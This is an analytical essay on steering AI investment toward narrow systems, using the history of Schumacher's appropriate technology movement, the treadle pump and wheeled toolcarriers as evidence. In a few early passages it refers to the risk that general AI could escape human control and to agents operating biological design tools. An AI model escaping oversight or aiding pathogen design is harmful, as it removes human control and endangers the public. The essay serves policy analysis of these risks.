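# Steering AI toward Narrow Tools: The Evidence from the Appropriate Technology Movement

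## What it would mean to steer AI toward narrow systems

Narrow AI is software that does one task or a few related tasks, such as reading eye scans or playing chess. General AI can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The same chatbot can draft a letter, translate a contract and find the fault in a computer program. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the infrastructure for general systems. Some researchers, economists and politicians want to shift more of that effort toward narrow systems through persuasion, public money or law. Some of the evidence on whether a technology can be redirected this way comes from history, including one long attempt by the appropriate technology movement, which from the 1960s tried to turn engineering toward smaller and simpler tools.

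Most people who favour narrow AI hope to keep most of AI's benefits while avoiding dangers they attribute to general systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes the case in full in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He says that people could not control such a system, that companies would use it to replace workers wholesale, and that it would concentrate power in a few firms or governments, or in the AI itself. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he contends that more limited tools could supply almost everything people want from AI, though he accepts that some things, such as cures for diseases, would take longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argues from usefulness instead. He thinks that building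 systems to imitate the range of things humans do misses the point about how AI can benefit people.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by more than 100 experts in February 2026, found that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as operating autonomously. It found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The case for steering therefore rests largely on what general systems may do later.

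### How developers build general and narrow systems

Almost all modern AI, narrow or general, consists of neural networks. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. To train one, developers repeatedly score its outputs and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. For a narrow system, the score measures performance on one task. An image classifier, for example, scores better when it assigns a higher probability to the correct label, and after enough repetitions it labels images well and does nothing else.

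A general system usually starts from a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns to predict text, and because that text includes translations, proofs, recipes and computer code, predicting it well requires some ability at each. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

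Developers then refine the result. In fine-tuning, they train the existing model further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. In distillation, they train a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers can also connect the model to a web browser, a memory and other software so that it can work as an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself.

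Anyone who wants a narrow product can train a network for one task alone or adapt a foundation model to it. The results may look identical to a user, but Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, warn against treating the two as equivalent. In their analysis of AI in policing, a general model's open-ended behaviour carries over into every application that contains it, including bespoke tools that look purpose-built.

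### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step. Capability is how well it performs the tasks within its range. Size and cost cover the computing power, equipment and money needed to build and run it. "Narrow" describes only breadth, but people in debates often assume that a narrow system is also passive, limited in capability and cheap.

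Generality and autonomy both come in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a scale from 0 to 5 for each. For generality, level 1 is mastery of a single task, such as one game, and level 2 is mastery of a closely related set, such as board games. Level 3 covers several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, level 4 covers most human cognitive domains, and level 5 covers all of them. For autonomy, a level 1 system automates one task while a person directly oversees the rest. A level 4 system does everything itself in certain circumstances, and a level 5 system needs no oversight.

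The table places five systems on the four properties. The numbered levels are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's; the other entries are descriptive.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Capability | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage Nuru, a crop-disease classifier | Very narrow: a few crop diseases and pests | Low: shows a diagnosis and advice | Better than agricultural advisers at its task | Free app that runs offline on a phone |
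| AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor | Narrow or general, depending on how one counts tasks | Low: returns a prediction | Beyond human ability at its task | Far less computing than a leading chatbot |
| Waymo driverless car | Level 2 | Level 4 | Drives without a person at the wheel, with remote help in unusual cases | A whole vehicle with radar, cameras and computers |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | Level 3 | Level 2 | Handles many requests, but a person must check the output | Large model in a data centre |
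| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a general agent | Level 3 | Level 3 | Coordinates several objectives over longer sequences of action | Large model in a data centre |

The chatbot and the agent have the same breadth. The agent differs mainly in having more autonomy and being able to pursue more complicated goals. The car has more autonomy than either but a smaller range of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made these assessments in April 2025, and agents have advanced since. According to one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

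Nuru shows how useful a narrow system can be. A farmer points a phone at a sick cassava plant, and the app draws boxes around the symptoms it detects, then gives a diagnosis and advice without a network connection. Its developers trained the cassava model on just 2,756 images of leaves. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared the app with people in East Africa. The app identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, against 40–58% for agricultural extension officers, who advise farmers, and 18–31% for farmers. In the field, its accuracy rose to 74–88% when users checked six leaves per plant.

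AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to classify. Aguirre lists it as narrow, and so do Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this kind to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design certain peptides. Both classifications are reasonable, since a biologist would see these as several jobs and a legislator with chatbots in mind would see them as one. But a subsidy or ban that depends on whether a system is narrow needs a rule for counting tasks, and AlphaFold could be narrow or general-purpose depending on the rule.

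### Small can be general, and narrow can be dangerous

Until recently a model that could run on a phone was almost certain to be narrow. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that Google released in 2026, takes up 2.58 gigabytes, according to Google's *Gemma 4* developer guide. It accepts text, images and sound, and Google DeepMind lists support for more than 140 languages across the Gemma 4 family. In the company's own tests, published on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, it outscored a version of the previous generation, Gemma 3, that has 27 billion weights and is far too large for a phone. It scored 37.5% against 20.8% on a mathematics competition, 44% against 29.1% on competitive programming problems and 43.4% against 42.4% on a test of advanced scientific knowledge. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, describes a version for Google's own phones that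 plans trips, suggests recipes and controls household devices offline.

A policy that rewards small or cheap AI would therefore also reward some general AI. The same caution applies to "Small AI", the World Bank's term for cheap applications that work on ordinary devices and weak connections.

Narrow systems are not always safe either. Some help biologists design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, and the same functions could help someone make a pathogen more harmful. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools of this kind. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern about misuse, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that each needed a closer look. General AI can add to the danger. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and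 colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents and found that they could carry out the first steps of operating such tools, which could reduce the expertise a malicious user needs. Aguirre likewise concedes that tools in general can be dangerous when he likens them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

Narrow systems are easier to test. Relins and Birks point out that the developer of a narrow system has to define a correct answer before training begins. Auditors can then count errors, compare error rates between ethnic or age groups, and examine which inputs drove a result. An open-ended written analysis has no agreed standard of correctness. Relins and Birks also acknowledge that police forces have used flawed narrow systems, including facial recognition, so being able to test a system does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. Part of the advantage they describe exists because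 narrow AI has been slow and expensive to build, which kept the number of systems low enough for regulators to follow. A campaign that made narrow AI cheap and plentiful would reduce that advantage.

### Three aims of steering

People who call for more narrow AI may be asking for any of three things, each much harder to achieve than the last.

The easiest approach is addition, which means building more narrow AI alongside general AI. This needs funders, data and buyers, but nobody has to stop doing anything. Some of it happens without steering. Kerry and Mishra see signs that companies are building specialised and general systems at the same time, citing GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, and DeepFleet, which Amazon uses to direct robot traffic. Addition can bring benefits that the market would otherwise neglect, but it leaves general AI, and whatever dangers come with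 it, unchanged.

A larger share for narrow AI is a harder goal, because it also depends on how fast general AI grows. Narrow AI could double in five years and still lose share if general AI grew faster. Kerry and Mishra report that most driverless cars and medical imaging systems still use specialised models, but also that businesses increasingly use generative AI, which produces text and images, for jobs that specialised systems used to do, such as fraud detection. To raise narrow AI's share despite this shift, a government or funder would have to change what developers earn or what customers pay. "Share" is also ambiguous. It could refer to research money, skilled staff, computing power or use, and a rise in one need not mean a rise in the others.

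The most demanding aim is to replace general AI with narrow AI. Someone would have to stop rival companies in rival countries from building general systems, or at least the most powerful ones. Aguirre proposes a partial version, which would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, breadth and capability but allow less powerful general models.

Which aim makes sense depends on the danger. A larger share for narrow AI would do little to prevent loss of control, because one uncontrollable system could be enough to cause a disaster, however many narrow ones exist. It could do more to protect jobs, since the number at risk depends on what employers buy, but Aguirre expects large job losses over a period of years even without AGI. Concentration of power depends heavily on who owns the systems, and a single company could own all the best narrow ones.

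### The appropriate technology movement as a test case

Appropriate technology is technology that people choose to fit their means, skills and surroundings. It is usually small, cheap and locally repairable. The appropriate technology movement grew out of doubts in the 1960s about industrial growth and about exporting advanced machinery to poor countries, where it could put labourers and artisans out of work. In *The Rise of the Appropriate Technology Movement*, Calvo recounts that the movement's best-known figure was the British economist E. F. Schumacher, who argued for small-scale, decentralised technology, founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group in London in 1966 and published *Small Is Beautiful* in 1973. The movement worried about machines displacing workers and communities coming to depend on large corporations, and similar concerns lie behind narrow AI today. The movement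 also tried to change what engineers built and what people used, and enough time has passed to see which of its tools lasted.

The movement wanted simplicity and local control but did not object to tools with many uses, so it is an imperfect precedent for steering AI toward narrow systems. A hammer is simple and cheap but has many uses, whereas a driverless car does one kind of job but is too complex for a village workshop to build or repair. By the movement's standards, a general model that runs offline on its owner's phone may be more appropriate than a narrow medical system that only its manufacturer can inspect. The movement's history is therefore better evidence about how far organised effort can redirect a technology than about whether narrow tools can compete with general ones.

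## How the appropriate technology movement tried to change what was built

The appropriate technology movement began with an argument about jobs in poor countries. E. F. Schumacher, an economist at Britain's National Coal Board from 1950 to 1970, made the argument. *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’* (Leonard, 2022) describes how he helped the board close some pits and mechanise others while he promoted simpler tools abroad. Three months in Burma in 1955 turned him against the industrial development plan that American consultants had written for the country. On visits to India in 1961 and 1962, he saw that development programmes were bringing advanced factories to a few cities, while most people lived in villages with too little work. This problem occupied him until his death in 1977.

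### Schumacher's case for a middle level of technology

In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) argued that modern industry grew up in rich countries, where capital is plentiful and workers are scarce, so engineers there design equipment that saves labour. Poor countries have little capital and many people who need work. A factory built on the rich-country pattern uses up their scarce capital and employs few of these people. Schumacher cited Puerto Rico, where an unusually vigorous development programme added about 5,000 factory jobs a year between 1952 and 1962. Without emigration, the island's labour force would have grown by about 40,000 a year.

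He also thought that modern factories destroyed jobs elsewhere, because their goods undercut village producers, who then moved to cities that could not employ them. Traditional tools were no solution, because people using them produced too little. Schumacher therefore wanted equipment between the two, which he called intermediate technology. He measured the level of a technology by the cost of equipment per workplace, using round, symbolic figures: £1 for traditional tools, £100 for the missing intermediate technology, and £1,000 for modern industry. A modern workplace actually cost about £2,000 at the time.

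The size of the gap determined whether a technology could spread without outside help. Schumacher estimated that in rich countries the equipment for one job cost about as much as a worker earned in a year. Someone who saved a month's pay every year could buy it in 12 years. If the equipment cost ten years' income, the same saver would need 120 years. Villagers could never copy a £1,000 technology, and he believed that seeing one led many to give up the work they already did.

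He drew four requirements from this. New workplaces had to be where people already lived, and cheap enough to create in large numbers. Production methods had to be simple, and production had to use mainly local materials and serve mainly local needs. An automated textile mill he visited in Africa failed to meet nearly all of these requirements. The manager described his own task as to "eliminate the human factor". To do so, the manager had imported the machines, the senior managers and the maintenance staff, and even the raw material, since local cotton was too short for top-quality yarn.

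Schumacher did not want a return to old methods. His examples included small oil refineries and ammonia plants that engineers had recently designed for small markets. According to provisional figures he quoted, such an ammonia plant cost about $30,000 per ton of daily capacity, compared with about $50,000 for a conventional plant. He also said development work in the modern sector should continue. In the terms used earlier for steering AI, he was asking mostly for addition, along with a larger share of foreign aid.

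### What a fixed budget buys

The number of workplaces a budget can create is the budget divided by the cost of equipment per workplace. With £1 million, a government could equip 1,000 people at £1,000 each or 10,000 at £100 each. At £1 each it could equip a million, but they would be no more productive than before.

Schumacher applied the same calculation to India in a 1971 talk, quoted in the Center for New Economics' *Unemployment and Productivity (Guide to Chapter 14)*. India's national income was about £15,000 million a year, so setting aside 5% of it for ten years would give the country £7,500 million to spend on creating jobs.

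| Equipment per workplace | Jobs over ten years | Jobs per year |
|---|---|---|
| £150 | 50 million | 5 million |
| £1,500 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| £5,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |

Schumacher mistakenly gave the last figure as about 170,000, but this does not affect his point. He left out growth in national income, reasoning that population growth would cancel it.

Counting jobs ignores how much each worker produces, and economists attacked him for this. When he presented his idea at a development conference in Cambridge in 1964, Nicholas Kaldor, a former wartime colleague, accused him of promoting the waste of capital. Kaldor argued that a tenfold increase in capital per worker might raise output per worker twentyfold. Suppose a worker with £100 of equipment makes one unit a year. A budget of £1 million then employs 10,000 people, who make 10,000 units. If each worker has £1,000 of equipment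 instead, the same budget employs only 1,000 people, but they make 20 units each, or 20,000 in total. There are a tenth as many jobs but twice the output, which Kaldor expected to bring faster growth.

Schumacher had three replies. He said that advanced machines in poor districts often stood idle for lack of supplies, transport or customers. If the modern plants in the example ran at half capacity, their advantage in output would disappear. He also denied that Kaldor had found a general law. Mechanisation raises output per worker, but not necessarily output per pound spent on equipment. If ten times the equipment made each worker only five times as productive, the cheap workplaces would produce twice as much in total as the expensive ones for the same money. Finally, he disputed that the budget was fixed, since unemployed people could make wheelbarrows and other tools themselves, and these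 are capital too.

The first two replies depend on facts that vary by industry. A 1981 collection of case studies edited by the economist A. S. Bhalla covered can-making, sugar, textiles, cement blocks and several other trades. According to the summary in Village Earth's *Background Reading*, the studies found that manufacturers had a real choice of techniques and often used expensive equipment where methods needing more labour would have been equally efficient. This supports Schumacher's claim that a choice existed, but it does not show that the middle option was usually best.

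Many of the Indian and African delegates at Cambridge were also dismissive and wanted the most advanced technology available. When accused of withholding the best technology, Schumacher replied that the accusation came from people who were not themselves in need. That may have been true of the delegates, but they could still have been right about what their countries needed.

Schumacher's explanation of why intermediate technology was rare shaped what the movement did next. He believed that people already knew enough "to set everybody to work", but that those using intermediate methods did not know of one another. Officials in poor countries took much of their technical advice from machinery exporters' catalogues, and aid agencies favoured large projects. Better information could fix the first two problems, but not the agencies' preference for large projects. Critics focused on this weakness,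 as Chokr (2024) notes in *Appropriate technology (AT) movement*. Schumacher accepted that powerful interests decided which industries a country developed, but assumed they would leave the choice of equipment open.

### The movement in rich countries

The movement had different aims in rich countries. Varma writes in *E. F. Schumacher* that in poor countries small-scale technology meant technology that gave ordinary people work, while in industrial countries it meant technology that did not damage the environment. Many Western supporters also wanted political autonomy, meaning that people and communities should control the tools they depended on.

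The social critic Ivan Illich gave this aim its best-known name, "conviviality". *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973) called a society "convivial" if its members could act as freely as possible, using tools that other people controlled as little as possible. Village Earth recounts his example of housing in Latin America, where manufacturers could have made cheap components for families to assemble themselves, but governments installed public utilities designed for standard modern houses. This made professionally built houses the norm and turned self-built ones into shanties. Better designs alone would not have satisfied Illich, who wanted society to limit specialisation and output.

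The physicist Amory Lovins applied similar ideas to energy. His *Energy Strategy* (1976) compared two paths for the United States over the next 50 years. The "hard" path, which he saw as existing policy, relied on rapid expansion of large, centralised plants, especially for electricity. The "soft" path combined efficiency with renewable sources that matched the scale and quality of energy each use required. A house needs only low-temperature heat, for example, so burning fuel in a power station to make electricity for heating wastes much of the fuel's energy. The soft path also included some fossil-fuel technologies for the transition.

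Lovins based much of his case on cost, comparing the investment needed to deliver or save energy equivalent to one barrel of oil a day. New coal-fired electricity cost about $150,000 and nuclear electricity $200,000–300,000, while efficiency often cost nothing to $3,500, and at most about $25,000. But according to Environment & Society Portal's *Soft Energy Paths*, Lovins considered the social and political effects to be the deepest difference between the paths. Greene (1978), in *An Introduction to AT*, reports that Lovins hoped political and economic power would also disperse if communities could fuel themselves.

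Lovins called the two paths mutually exclusive because commitments to the hard path could foreclose the soft one. He therefore wanted one kind of technology to replace another over time, whereas Schumacher would have let both grow. Some people in the movement doubted that decentralised energy could bring political change, and asked whether it could spread at all while powerful institutions profited from large plants. David Dickson had already argued in *The Politics of Alternative Technology* (1974) that new tools would not automatically bring political change and that people would have to fight for it separately.

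The counterculture supplied some of the movement's members and much of its style. In 1978 Greene found a fair number of 1960s radicals in the movement, but he attributed most of its popularity to environmentalism and, more recently, to the prospect of scarce and expensive oil. Members experimented with windmills, solar heating, organic farming and pedal-powered tools. Many hoped to become self-sufficient, whereas Schumacher's villagers wanted paid work and better tools.

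The movement's aims were too varied for a single list of devices to define it. Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, argues that "appropriate technology" is best understood as a way of choosing technology to fit a place, its people and their goals. In an example he gives from India, small plants for making gas from dung increased inequality in villages dominated by a few landowners, and researchers concluded that larger plants owned jointly by peasants would help the poor more.

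### Design groups, catalogues and demonstrations

Schumacher's Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG) began with about 20 volunteers, including George McRobie, his assistant at the coal board. In 1965 it could not afford to pay Schumacher to leave the coal board. Its first large project was a catalogue, *Tools for Progress*, which it published in 1967 after a year of research. Readers could look up equipment for farming, building, fishing, water supply and other work, and find a British supplier for every item illustrated.

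The catalogue was a direct response to Schumacher's complaint about machinery exporters, but it also helped British firms export and did little to meet his requirement that production use local materials. Leonard found that it carried advertisements for artificial fertiliser and for greenhouse smoke bombs containing pesticides such as DDT, which were at odds with the movement's wholesome reputation. The catalogue brought in inquiries from many countries, and from 1968 ITDG set up panels of volunteer experts to answer them. The first panel covered building, the second water supply, and later ones agriculture, health and cooperatives. ITDG also developed machines, including one that made egg cartons in quantities small enough for a rural market.

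American scientists and engineers founded Volunteers in Technical Assistance (VITA) in 1959, before ITDG existed. Its members answered technical questions by post and published a handbook of village technology. In the Netherlands, volunteer groups formed TOOL in 1974 to do similar work. In Germany, the state agency for technical cooperation set up the German Appropriate Technology Exchange (GATE) for the same purpose in 1978.

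Manuals became one of the movement's main products. The *Appropriate Technology Sourcebook*, which Village Earth now hosts, summarises more than 1,150 do-it-yourself books. Someone with a workshop could use one of these books to build a pump or a stove without paying for a patent or hiring an engineer. But the reader still had to find the book, understand it, get the materials and persuade someone to buy the result.

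Demonstration projects were meant to deal with part of this problem by letting people see the tools at work. At Karen in Kenya, a village technology unit displayed working machines and had a workshop and a simple laboratory for testing devices. The New Alchemy Institute, on Cape Cod in Massachusetts, designed buildings it called "arks", which were meant to supply a family's food, energy and shelter. It hoped each would cost no more than an ordinary new house. The Canadian government paid for the institute's most complete ark, on Prince Edward Island.

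### Donors and government offices

In his 1971 talk, Schumacher complained that ITDG was still almost the only organisation doing this work, when there should be dozens with proper funding. By 1978, according to Greene, a directory funded by the US National Science Foundation listed about 200 American groups and projects and 70 in other countries. The year before, Schumacher had drawn standing-room-only audiences on a six-week American tour and had met President Carter.

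Public money paid for much of this growth. The US Agency for International Development set up and funded Appropriate Technology International (ATI), a non-profit that supported work in poor countries. At home, the federal Community Services Administration backed a National Center for Appropriate Technology, and the Department of Energy ran a grants programme. Governor Jerry Brown of California, an admirer of Schumacher, created a state Office of Appropriate Technology in 1976, and Santa Clara County had an office of its own.

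Poor countries made similar efforts. India's Ministry of Industry opened a unit for appropriate technology in 1971, and several leading technical institutes then set up research centres, though Varma judges that the programme "did not get very far". United Nations agencies for the environment and for industrial development also adopted the idea. In a 1983 book surveying the field, the researchers Nicolas Jéquier and Gérard Blanc found that governments had become its main source of funds, especially in developing countries. They compared the movement's entry into ministries, banks and political parties to the spread of termites.

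This success made many of the organisations dependent on politicians. George Deukmejian, who succeeded Brown as governor in 1983, closed California's office. ATI lasted longer, changed its name to EnterpriseWorks and merged with VITA in 2005. GATE remained part of the German aid agency, which merged with two other bodies in 2011. ITDG has lasted longest. It grew considerably, renamed itself Practical Action in 2005 and still operates.

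### Supplying designs and changing demand

Almost all of these methods increased the supply of designs. Catalogues and expert panels made existing tools easier to find, design groups added new ones, and manuals let people make them at home. Demonstrations could also create some demand by showing buyers that a tool worked. None of these methods changed the price of competing factory goods, aid agencies' rules or what villagers could afford. Government backing did not necessarily change these conditions either, because an office or grants programme could spend its money on more designs.

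Bhalla's case studies attributed the needless use of expensive equipment to "imperfect knowledge and inappropriate selection systems". A catalogue can correct imperfect knowledge, but if a ministry's purchasing rules or a lender's conditions favour large plants, officials who have read the catalogue will still choose them. The economist Frances Stewart went further in *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977), arguing that once a country had built its cities, infrastructure and consumer habits around imported technology, local alternatives might be unable to compete even if they were better for society.

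The movement's thinkers had ideas about demand and prices too. Schumacher suggested paying villagers to work on public projects so that they could buy goods their neighbours made. He warned that unless local producers supplied those goods, the money would go to imports. Lovins objected that subsidies and regulations kept American energy prices artificially low, and that taxpayers covered 20% of the cost of new power stations. Removing such support would have made efficiency more attractive to every household and company, whether or not they had heard of the soft path. But volunteers, who could publish a manual themselves, needed governments to finance public works or end a subsidy.

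Governments occasionally used their power as buyers. Kenya's rural access roads programme chose methods that relied on labour instead of heavy machines, and by early 1984 it had completed more than 7,000 kilometres of road. Villagers then maintained short sections under contract. Because the state created the demand, nobody had to persuade individual customers to prefer the simpler method.

Market structure also mattered. In 1970s Britain, a state monopoly ran the electricity system and preferred large power stations, which left almost no opening for small wind turbines. Organic growers faced a less concentrated industry and could sell directly to sympathetic customers. Practical Action now tries to influence rules as well as designs. According to its *small is beautiful*, the organization gave workers who empty latrines in Bangladesh safer equipment and helped them form cooperatives to secure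 fair wages. It then took the model to the national government, which is building it into policy.

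## Which of the movement's tools spread, and which did not

Few of the movement's designs found many users. Paul Polak, who founded the American non-profit International Development Enterprises (IDE) to sell cheap equipment to poor farmers, wrote in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* (2010) that he knew of only a handful that had reached more than 10,000 of the people who needed them. This is a personal estimate by a man who blamed the failures on well-meaning tinkerers and built his own organisation on the opposite approach. The histories of four tools suggest why a few designs spread so much further than the rest.

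### The treadle pump in Bangladesh

In much of Bangladesh, water lies only a few metres under the fields. A farmer who can lift it during the dry winter can grow an extra crop of rice or vegetables. In the 1970s, those who could not afford a motor pump used scoops, swing baskets or hand pumps, or bought water from a neighbour with an engine. In 1979 the Norwegian engineer Gunnar Barnes and colleagues at the Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service, an aid organisation in the northwest, developed a pump that farmers could work with their legs instead of their arms.

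The operator of a treadle pump stands on two long poles, called treadles, and shifts weight from one foot to the other. Each treadle drives a piston in one of two sheet-metal cylinders, and both cylinders draw from the same pipe. One piston lifts water while the other returns, so the flow hardly stops. With only one cylinder, the operator would waste effort setting the water in motion again at every stroke. Shah, Alam and colleagues report in *Pedaling out of Poverty* that the pump can raise water by up to 7 metres but works best at 3 to 3.5 metres, where it delivers a little over a litre per second. That is enough to irrigate about 0.28 hectares. Most people rest after 30 or 40 minutes.

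An installed treadle pump cost 1,000–1,300 taka ($20–26), mostly for the well and its pipe, according to a case study that the Water and Sanitation Program (2000) produced with IDE. This was three or four weeks of average Bangladeshi income. By Schumacher's arithmetic, a villager who saved one month's pay a year could buy the pump within a year. A small Chinese diesel pump cost 9,000–10,000 taka.

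The pump's low price was not enough to make it spread. The aid organisation began production in 1980, paid half the price of each farmer's pump and had about 200 extension workers promoting it. By 1984 the organisation was selling only 7,000 pumps a year, mostly in the north, because it lacked manufacturing capacity and a national network of shops.

IDE took up the pump in 1985 and treated it as a consumer product. It bought pumps from private workshops, inspected and branded them, sold them to rural hardware shops, and trained installers. Its staff toured the countryside showing a 90-minute film that included the pump in a local story. Audiences averaged 3,000. By 1988, 20 independent workshops had entered the business without IDE's help. They needed little more than equipment for rolling and welding metal. By 2000, Bangladesh had 84 manufacturers, 962 dealers and 2,420 mechanics who installed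 and repaired the pumps.

IDE soon disagreed with its customers about quality. The Water and Sanitation Program compared pump heads, the part above ground, in three thicknesses of metal:

| Metal | Retail price | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 16-gauge (thickest) | 230–300 taka | 5–7 years |
| 18-gauge | 220–260 taka | 3–5 years |
| 20-gauge (thinnest) | 180–200 taka | 1–2 years |

The thickest pump is the best value over its lifetime, yet half of all buyers chose the thinnest. IDE came to think that many of them were making an informed choice. A farmer short of cash at planting time could spend the savings on seed or fertiliser and replace the pump after a harvest.

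IDE learned this by losing customers. Between 1988 and 1990, while it insisted on high quality, its affiliates' sales fell by more than 40% and competitors' sales more than tripled. Sales recovered after IDE began offering three grades. The Water and Sanitation Program's account puts more weight on the harm from bad pumps, which it says disappointed customers and reduced sales in two districts after IDE withdrew. Both effects may have been real, but farmers' purchases suggest that most preferred to buy a poor pump when they could not afford a good one.

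Nobody took a census of treadle pumps, so the figures are estimates. IDE's usual figure for Bangladesh was 1.3 million sold by 2000, including replacements. Shah and colleagues checked this against surveys of manufacturers, who had been making roughly 145,000 a year in the early 1990s, and concluded that sales had probably passed one million, with 700,000–800,000 pumps still in use. *Treadle pump*, a technical entry from the Rural Water Supply Network, later put sales at about two million each in Bangladesh and India.

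India was slower to take up the pump, although its potential market was much larger. By 2000 IDE had sold only about 200,000 pumps in eastern India and the plains of Nepal. There IDE let only a few approved manufacturers make a single high-quality brand, and it set the retail price and dealers' margins itself. Shah and colleagues thought this control held back sales, and recommended cheaper models and more competition. The comparison gives their view some support, but IDE had also started a decade later in India, and some Indian states subsidised diesel pumps, both of which may have reduced sales.

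#### How much farmers gained

IDE claimed that each pump raised a household's net income by $100 a year. Shah and colleagues, whose study IDE supported, called this figure conservative. They surveyed about 2,400 households in India, Nepal and Bangladesh and estimated the gain by comparing the value of pump owners' crops with that of their neighbours' crops, rather than measuring income directly. Pump owners often had more land than neighbours without any pump, so they might have done better anyway.

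In a separate survey in Nepal, 100 buyers recalled their farm accounts from before and after the purchase. About 40% had gained $70 a year or less, another 40% had gained $70–110, and the rest had gained more. These figures rely on memory and cannot separate the pump's effect from that of a good year. But a gain of only $50 would have paid for the pump within a year, so the investment looks sound even if the famous figure is too high.

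Earning money with the pump took hard work. Shah and colleagues met a Bangladeshi farmer, Abdul Rahim, who was growing aubergines on 0.13 hectares of former wasteland. He expected to sell $1,600 worth in under a year after spending $350 on supplies. Two men took turns to pedal for 10 to 12 hours a day over six or seven months, and the crop needed about 400 days of labour in all. His expected profit was therefore about $3 per day of labour, and the researchers presented him as an example of the best the pump could do. Most users earned less, though the researchers put the return on their labour at 1.5 to 2.5 times the local wage.

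The public cost was small. In a 2019 assessment reprinted by the OPEC Fund (2023), Hall and Dijkman estimated that donors spent $10 million, farmers invested $40 million and the pumps returned $150 million a year. That return works out to more than $100 a year for every pump ever sold. If 750,000 pumps were in use and the average gain was $70, they would return about $50 million a year, still five times donors' total spending.

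#### Cheap engines overtake the pump

Bangladesh had restricted imports of Chinese farm equipment because officials considered it inferior. After it lifted the restrictions in the late 1980s, traders began importing Chinese diesel engines that were lighter and cheaper than the Japanese and Indian models, and farmers bought them. *Rural and Agricultural Mechanization* (Biggs and Justice, 2015) puts the number of shallow wells with motor pumps at about 224,000 in 1989, 325,000 in 1996 and 1.43 million in 2010.

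In 2002 researchers tried even smaller, two-horsepower engines at 24 sites in northern Bangladesh. Ahmed, Sarker and colleagues (2006) reported in *Enhancing irrigation and production capacity of small farmers* that these were replacing both manual irrigation and larger engines. One of the four researchers worked for IDE. Across the border in North Bengal, farmers also abandoned treadle pumps as small engines became affordable, neighbours began renting them out, and rising wages made hours of pedalling less worthwhile.

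Engineering for Change (2024), which catalogues technology for poor communities, found no evidence that IDE still promoted the treadle pump. Diesel now powers about 71% of Bangladesh's motorised irrigation equipment, according to Dawn's *Bangladeshi farmers test solar irrigation as fuel costs bite* (2026). As Schumacher wanted from an intermediate technology, the pump helped people who could not yet afford an engine. But some of its first buyers used it only until they could get one, and it did not turn irrigation away from engines.

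### The wheeled toolcarrier, a general machine that farmers refused

The toolcarrier, a steel frame on two wheels pulled by oxen, was meant to do many jobs. A farmer could attach a plough, a seeder, a cultivator or the body of a cart, and the driver could ride instead of walking behind. Each traditional implement has its own frame and beam, and engineers reasoned that one good frame would be cheaper than several poor ones.

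Starkey's *Perfected yet rejected* traces three decades of work on animal-drawn wheeled toolcarriers, covering some 50 designs and experience in more than 30 countries. Engineers and aid agencies everywhere described the machines as successful. But manufacturers made only about 10,000, many of them for aid projects, and Starkey found that hardly any farmers used them as multi-purpose implements for several years. Most either abandoned them or kept them as carts. A 1988 notice in the agricultural magazine *Spore*, also titled "Perfected yet rejected", called them "an engineering success, but a farming failure".

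A supporter's figures help explain the refusal. In *Animal-Drawn Wheeled Tool Carrier*, a 1985 article based partly on his own work with the machines in India and Brazil, Lal conceded that they were heavier, more expensive and less manoeuvrable than ordinary implements. He reported that on conventional flat fields in India, a toolcarrier saved 6% of the working time for castor beans and 27% for millet grown with pigeon peas.

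Whether this justified the price depended on farm size. When Lal assumed that a toolcarrier and a set of single-purpose tools could each serve 15 hectares, the single-purpose tools were cheaper per hectare at every farm size under traditional cultivation. He then assumed that the single-purpose set could serve only 5 hectares, so a bigger farm would need a second set and another pair of oxen. This made the toolcarrier cheaper above 5 hectares. But many of the farmers whom development agencies hoped to help had much less land. In the region where IDE sold its pumps, the average marginal farm was under 1 hectare.

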